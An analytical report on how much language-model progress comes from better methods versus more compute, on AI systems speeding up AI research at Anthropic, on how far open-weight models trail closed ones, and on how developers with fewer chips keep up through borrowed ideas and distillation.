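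Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. Four of the newer components should together have been worth 3.55, but when the researchers replaced all four at once the difference was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit each other. (The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.)

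A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. The total gain came to about 76-fold after including other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The 22,000-fold figure is about 290 times larger.

Most of what was missing turned up when the researchers increased the scale. Theirs are the experiments in which the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. In the latest revision of the study, ten times more compute removes about 19% of a transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the gap keeps widening. Extending both lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, gives:

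352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Replacing LSTMs with transformers produced the 352-fold gain. The 3.7-fold gain came from correcting the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, and the 2.6-fold gain came from all the improvements that help equally at every scale. In logarithmic terms, the first two gains make up 88% of the total, and both depend on scale.

This total is uncertain and has already changed. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The largest network in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight old graphics chips. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total to between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each of those cases, so that finding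 is more reliable than the total.

### A gain that needs both

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate what would have happened if compute had stood still. From 2017 to 2025, methods became 21,400 times as efficient as compute grew along its actual path. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods would have been only 155 times as efficient. The table shows effective compute in both cases, assuming the actual path ended at 10²³ FLOP.

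| Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute with old methods | Effective compute with new methods | Gain from the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 155 |
| 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.14 × 10²⁷ | 21,400 |

How much credit methods and compute each get depends on which improves first. If researchers improve the methods while training runs are still small, the methods get credit for a 155-fold gain in effective compute. When developers later buy more chips, effective compute rises by a factor of 13.8 million, which is 138 times the 100,000-fold gain from the chips alone. If the chips come first, they get credit for a factor of 100,000 and the new methods get credit for 21,400. The extra factor of 138 appears only when both have happened, so any rule for dividing it is arbitrary.

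The choice of baseline causes a related problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing any new methods. Its methods improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but are always twice as good as ordinary transformers and never improve relative to them. A forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of invention will expect new ideas when the developer is only training larger models.

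Forethought suspects that the study understates how much the gains from better methods depend on scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. One later estimate puts that gain at a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and another puts it at 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. Other methods may help less as compute grows. Forethought cites work in which filtering the training data helped small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some of its practice problems, which suggests that its gains depend on scale too, but nobody has a comparable measurement.

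Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested scale dependence directly by training GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Two methods that they expected to need scale were sparse attention and multi-query attention, in which all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. In the smaller model both did harm, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67. In the larger one they nearly broke even, at 0.96 and 0.93. (The printed results don't quite fit together. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, which should have put its gain above one.)

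Sanderson and colleagues also tested three methods that they expected to help at any scale. Together, the methods gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger. The researchers conclude that such methods would let progress continue even if compute were frozen. That may be true, but the gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size, so it does not look independent of scale. The experiment used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished learning, so it can't show where the decline ends.

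### Better data counts as a method

Most of these estimates combine the gains from better data and better model design. Patel and Han separated them, attributing a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model design. They trained combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public datasets using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

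Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025 and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains shrink in combination, so combining the separate gains from a list of breakthroughs can overstate total progress.

The figure of 12 may not apply to large models. A small model has limited capacity, so every page of junk displaces something useful, while a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Patel and Han think the figure of 3.7 understates the gains from design, because much design research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a problem that doesn't arise in small experiments.

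Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that even reinforcement learning owes part of its success to better data, since it began to work once better training had produced models that sometimes got the answer right unaided. Ho finds the general argument that most algorithmic progress comes from data persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so if methods improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two networks do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

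Nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Byrnes describes these figures as guesses and acknowledges having no experience training language models.

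He also describes an easy way to count the same progress twice. A company might run its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, then buy many more and find that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Inside the company, that feels like a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by the usual 60% has already counted that gain as compute.

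### Does compute explain the frontier?

The firmest answer in favour of compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score is a model's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, adjusted for lucky guesses. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of score / (100% − score). The period term captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

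A model that scores 20% has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Shared progress between the first period and the last adds 0.69, the same as 7.5 times more compute, and raises the score to 33%. By the study's figures, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 factors of ten. Each factor of ten adds 0.79, so this growth alone adds 2.92 and raises the score from 20% to 82%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

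The study's conclusion depends on its figure of 5,000-fold growth in compute, which is the ratio between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B, the best models in its data for the last period and the first. Llama's compute can be calculated from its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-4.5 the study uses 4 × 10²⁷, based on unofficial estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the right figure is nearer 2 × 10²⁶, and compute grew about 240-fold.

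The regression fits only if GPT-4.5 used its compute much less effectively than Llama 2 did, by 1.3 log-odds, which suggests that something is wrong. With the lower estimate, about three quarters of that shortfall disappears.

Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period, and used more than 20 times as much compute. The table keeps the study's value of 0.79 and changes only the comparison.

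| What changes | Factor | Added log-odds | A score of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, first period to last | Equivalent to 7.5 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Compute, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, study's figure | 5,000 | 2.92 | 82% |
| Compute, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, lower estimate | 240 | 1.88 | 62% |
| Compute, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 0.79 | 35% |

If the frontier began at GPT-4, compute and shared methods contributed about equally. Correcting the data would also change the 0.79 somewhat, so these estimates are rough.

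Mertens and colleagues knew that the estimates for closed models were shaky and repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and they put its compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. That is the figure one gets by counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters for every token, although the model uses only 37 billion. With the active parameters, V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times as much as Llama 2 70B and not 70 times. Its score was 73% against Llama's 30%, a rise of 1.8 log-odds, and a fourfold increase in compute explains roughly a quarter of it. So the check meant to support the result points the other way once the compute is right. (The table that reports this check is also faulty. Its components sum to 1.2, and the total beneath them is 2.5.)

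One of the study's regressions also weakens its main finding. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.80. In that group, shared progress had the same effect as increasing compute about 50-fold, rather than 7.5-fold.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. When the ten excluded models are added, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. Since the data stop in March 2025, they miss most of the period in which developers got large gains from post-training.

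The evidence on smaller models is more solid. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Some companies were also far more efficient than others, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer. A good part of that advantage probably comes from its Phi models, which learned from synthetic text written by larger models. Phi's total excludes the compute that went into those larger models.

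### Matching a known model and building a better one

Estimates of progress are highest when they measure how little training compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by how much he trusted each line.

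Suppose the first model to reach some level takes 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed to match it falls about threefold a year, which was Ho's original rate, a follower needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. If it falls 16-fold, the follower needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and if it falls 60-fold, 1.7 × 10²⁴, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used. Scher expected about a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

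The interval is wide because each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so two unusual ones can give it an implausible slope. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold saving every month, or about 244-million-fold in a year.

Still, there are good reasons to expect matching to be faster than advancing. A follower can use distillation to copy much of the model it wants to match. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but it needed a trained BERT to learn from. Likewise, if the leader had not spent its 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower would have had no outputs to learn from and could not have reached that level with 3 × 10²⁴.

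So a 30-fold saving for the follower does not mean the leader can now do 30 times more with its own chips, because distillation moves existing ability into a model that needs less compute. To go beyond the best existing model, a developer needs methods that work without a better model to learn from, and the studies of pre-training suggest that those methods become at most a few times more efficient each year. A follower also knows that the goal is reachable, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can choose its training data with the same benchmarks in mind.

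Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Compute for experiments

All of these studies count the compute used in a model's training run, but none counts the large amount used in the experiments that produced its methods. If the public estimates of OpenAI's spending that Patel put to Sutskever are roughly right, experiments use most of the company's research compute. Developers don't publish how much of their compute goes to experiments and how much to training runs.

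Some methods work at one scale but not at another, which helps to explain the bill. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods help only larger models. Training GPT-2 to write out its reasoning, for example, would probably have achieved little.

Forethought adds that large experiments make good ideas easier to recognise. At 2026 scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously outperform an LSTM, whereas at small scale a well-tuned LSTM might obscure the transformer's advantage. If so, the growth of compute helped produce better methods, and a developer that couldn't run large experiments would find fewer such methods, however talented its staff.

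### AI systems that do the research

Since 2025, AI systems have taken over some of the work of finding better methods. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring the effect. It examined internal data on model performance, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

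Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of a capability index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

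METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

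In the formula for effective compute, this speed-up counts as better methods, because training compute doesn't account for it. But the AI systems that do the research run on chips, so a company with spare chips can develop better methods by running more copies of its model to write code and run experiments. A shortage of chips therefore limits a company's progress on methods as well as its training compute.

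Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, reads its figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

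In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. His remark is weaker evidence than METR's measurements. Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

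Whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips depends on how much additional research effort improves the methods. If doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles the methods' efficiency, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, the process dies out. Existing estimates disagree about which is the case. Ho thinks they contain two errors with opposite effects. They are based on methods becoming only three times as efficient each year, which is probably too low, but they also count gains from scaling up old ideas as the result of research effort. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold such a process back.

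### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would train models with old and new methods at each of several levels of compute. One set of runs would use the training recipes of 2017, 2020 and 2025, and another would combine each recipe with old and new data. Each combination would need its own tuning, since comparison with a badly tuned LSTM makes the transformer look better than it is. Researchers would evaluate all the models on the same unpublished tests and train none of them on a stronger model's outputs. If the gain from new methods were the same at every level of compute, researchers could cleanly separate the contributions of methods and compute. If the gain grew with compute, the experiment would still measure by how much, without extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

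Much of this is affordable. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $21,000 at $2 per chip-hour and the speed DeepSeek got from its chips. LSTMs would cost several times more because they leave much of each chip idle, and tuning requires many runs, but a university with a decent grant could pay for it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a single run costs about $160 million. Only a leading developer could pay for that, and it would have to spend the money on a model it knew was obsolete.

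Post-training needs a separate experiment, in which developers apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of different sizes and record the compute used for each. To measure how much AI agents contribute to research, a developer could randomly assign projects to teams with and without agents and give both the same amount of compute for experiments. A third group with no agents but more compute would show how much extra compute is needed to match the agents' contribution.

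## How far open models trail closed ones

Matching a known model takes much less compute than building a better one, so developers of open-weight models can stay fairly close behind the closed leaders. On December 3, 2026, they were about three months behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

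Other estimates from the past 14 months put the lag at three to ten months. Some of that spread may reflect real change, but much of it comes from what people measured and how.

### Calculating a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula:

lag = D − T

D is the date the open model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

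Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, on November 18, 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.5 in the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, while the previous leader, GPT-5 Pro, had 150.2.

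April 20, 2026 − November 18, 2025 = 153 days, or five months

The public leader on April 20 was GPT-5.4 Pro. It scored 157.7, about six points more than Kimi K2.6.

These scores are estimates, and Kimi K2.6's confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already matched it on August 7, 2025, and the lag was more than eight months. If it was at the top, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of every public closed model and there was no lag at all. A later table from Epoch AI puts the score at 151.0, with a 90% interval of 149.4 to 152.6. That gives a lag of between five and eight months. (Both calculations treat the closed models' scores as exact, which they aren't.)

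A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring on launch day gives a model's lowest figure. Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model on May 28, when its lag had reached 191 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI avoids the launch-day problem by averaging the daily lag between open and closed models over a period. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months.

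The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the average lag to six months.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were eight points behind on average during those months, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared:

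8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. A 2026 forum study of 17 benchmarks found a much longer lag on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public.

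| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since 2023 on its index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January on its index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Forum study | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Forum study | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
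| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 |

Raschka's three-month estimate does not show that the lag shrank after May, because it uses a different index from Epoch AI's. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out on July 27, while on Epoch AI's index the first closed model to beat it, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out 144 days before that date.

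Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag could be longer than the lag between open and closed models, because for part of that time the best open-weight models came from Meta, an American company.

### Four answers for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and estimates of its lag behind closed models range from three weeks to seven months. The company placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. On an Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 gives a lag of six months. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

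CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 91.4%, against 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. But when all the leading models score above 90% on a test, it can show little difference between them. In PortBench, a private CAISI test, a model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

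It is tempting to conclude that Z.ai had tuned its model to the public tests. CAISI's own statistical method offers a way to check. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

When two models take the same test, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds should be the same on every test.

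GPT-5.5's odds of success were 5.0 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, but only 1.4 times on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software. The smaller gap on the public test might mean that GLM-5.2 was tuned for it, or that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at the kind of work in PortBench. Opus 4.8's results point toward the second explanation, since its odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The results contradict Z.ai's claim about coding, since even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2 on PortBench, but they aren't enough to show whether open models in general do worse on private tests.

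### Public and private tests

The forum study has more data on that question. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model crossed each threshold the first open model did. This produced about 110 measurements, and the lag on private benchmarks was nearly twice the lag on public ones.

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without meaning to cheat. The questions may turn up in the training data, or the developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. The score then rises more than the model's general ability. Epoch AI thinks that open-weight developers tune to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, so its estimates of how far open models trail may be too short.

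In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their whole reputation to this. Open models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML, which consists of odd machine-learning problems, but are surprisingly strong on many others.

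The lag measured on private tests may also be an overestimate. People who run these tests often use an outside hosting company for Chinese models to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Some of the tests were not fully private. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models cross a threshold early. All three reasoning benchmarks in the study were private, so some of the extra lag may arise because open models are weaker at reasoning, not because the tests were secret.

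The forum study suggests that the lag is probably even longer on everyday work than on private tests, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. This is a guess, and nobody has measured the lag on everyday work well.

### Unreleased models and the time to catch up

All these lags start from the day a closed model became public, but the developer had the model before that. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider that Anthropic's Mythos may have finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5, a lag that would grow to 289 days if counted from mid-February. A fair comparison would also end the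 count on the date Ergo finished training, which would shorten the lag.

A lag is also backward-looking. Raschka's 93 days means that Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached the level closed models had in early September, not that an open model will match Fable 5.2 within 93 days. No open model has scored 368 yet, so nobody knows how long that will take. If closed developers have just made an unusually large advance, the lag will not reflect it until an open model catches up.

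### Where open models are level and where they trail

In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the gap between open and closed models varies by task, though most of the scores come from the models' makers. Kimi K3 entered a public ranking of website and interface coding in first place, based on blind votes by developers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on FrontierSWE, the test of difficult programming projects, scoring 81.2 against 86.6 for Fable 5.

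Fable 5's largest lead was in professional work, where it was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Its lead over open models in general may have been short-lived, given GLM-5.3's result on such work in August.

The difference on very long documents was much larger. In one test, the model has to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, although DeepSeek's model came out two months later. A law firm searching a whole case file would notice this difference, unlike a company that wants a web page.

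Open models were also about seven months behind closed ones at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that they were six to seven months behind in cyber abilities.

### Does the lag move in cycles?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line hides a repeating pattern. A closed developer finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead. Other developers work out the method, copy it and close the gap, until somebody finds the next one. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose a different set of benchmarks for each. On each benchmark, the best model in an era gets 100, and a model's overall score is its average across the era's benchmarks.

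In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 12.1 points behind it, and an updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era.

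The result rests on only three eras and depends on where each one starts. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by about 30% between the last two eras rather than halving. The result also depends on the choice of tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models still had not caught up with o1 on WeirdML after 11 months, although Cloutier and colleagues put the catch-up time at 8.5 months.

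An open model that matches the first closed model of an era may still trail the leader, because closed developers keep releasing new models. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading closed developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Open developers also caught up faster in each era, but their catch-up times equal about 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 of these release intervals.

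The forum study fits the cycle less well. It found the smallest lag around January 2025, only four months after o1-preview, when a simple version of the theory would predict a large one. The lag has since grown on both public and private tests. The idea that new methods give closed developers a temporary lead seems sound, but whether each lead is shorter than the last is much less certain.

Lambert describes a similar pattern, in which benchmarks shift focus every 12 to 18 months. He expects them to shift next to specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where less training data is public than in programming, and he thinks open models will struggle to keep up there. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against relying on their own benchmark scores. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their work.

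### What would show a lasting change

Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model revives the claim that the gap has never been smaller. The lag is shortest when these models come out. Trend lines are not much more reliable. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index to zero on that date, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days that day.

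Better evidence that open models are catching up would be a fall in the average daily lag over a year or more, calculated with the same rule and index throughout. The lag should also fall on private tests, with every model running on a host that the testers have checked. If it fell only on public tests, the more likely explanation would be that open models had been tuned to those tests.

The cycle theory needs a test fixed in advance. When the next training method appears, somebody should choose the benchmarks and the closed model to match before any open developer responds, then time the response. It would also help to record how long each closed record stands before an open model matches it, starting with Fable 5.2's 368. If closed developers told outside evaluators when each model finished training, researchers could measure the lag behind the best models in existence, not only those on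 sale.

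## How developers with fewer chips keep up

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short, given how much more the leaders spend on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two Chinese developers combined, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models). OpenAI outspent them by even more.

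If everyone's methods were equally good, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level once its own effective compute had grown tenfold. The lag would be:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

The gap is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and yearly growth is the factor by which both increase each year. The table gives the lag for two illustrative growth rates.

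| Gap in effective compute | Lag if effective compute grows fourfold a year | Lag if it grows twelvefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 3.3 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |

Measured lags of three to ten months are shorter than either figure for a tenfold gap. So either the followers have found ways to save compute that the leaders lack, or the gap in compute used to develop models is smaller than the gap in total spending.

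The second is at least partly true, because Anthropic's bill includes running Claude for its customers. In *Open models recap*, the analyst Florian Brand told Lambert that Chinese developers have far fewer paying customers to serve, so more of their chips are free for training. That can change quickly. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

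As for savings, Epoch AI points out that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

### Borrowed ideas

Followers get many of their methods from published research. Kimi K3's attention mechanism is closely related to Gated Delta Networks, a design introduced in late 2024 that academics did much to develop. Lambert notes that such designs had reached frontier-scale models by mid-2026, and that Alibaba and Nvidia use related ones.

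Followers can also reconstruct methods that the leaders keep secret. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several developers produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

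Knowing that something works saves money, since OpenAI had to pay for the failed approaches to reasoning as well as the one that succeeded. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that not trying to push the frontier helps.

Epoch AI doubts that borrowing ideas can make up for a tenfold gap, because the leaders also read their competitors' papers, and open-weight developers publish a lot. Researchers who change jobs also take their knowledge to either side, and the leaders pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly double what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

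MiniMax and Zhipu both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's analysis of financial figures the companies had disclosed. If borrowing were enough, they could have skipped most of those experiments. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

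### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the developer wants a model that fixes bugs in software. The web has plenty of finished code, but few pages show how a programmer found a bug, tried two fixes and abandoned one. A strong teacher can write out the whole process for a million bugs the developer chooses, and the developer can run the repaired programs and keep only the examples where the fix worked. Nearly every token in this data helps the student learn to fix bugs, which isn't true of ordinary web text.

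The teacher's probabilities contain still more information. A web page with the sentence "I really like chocolate" shows the student one word that can follow "like", while a teacher that gives "chocolate" 30%, "music" 20% and "you" 10% shows it several words and how likely each is. Closed services rarely give customers the full probabilities, which is one reason some people think "distillation" is the wrong word for training on their answers.

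A developer doesn't need much text for this. Epoch AI puts the amount at about 4 billion tokens for distilling DeepSeek-R1. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on that much text would take:

C ≈ 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Pre-training the same model on 36 trillion tokens would take 9,000 times as much computing power as training it on a teacher model's answers. The student model still needs pre-training, because the teacher's answers build on abilities the student must already have.

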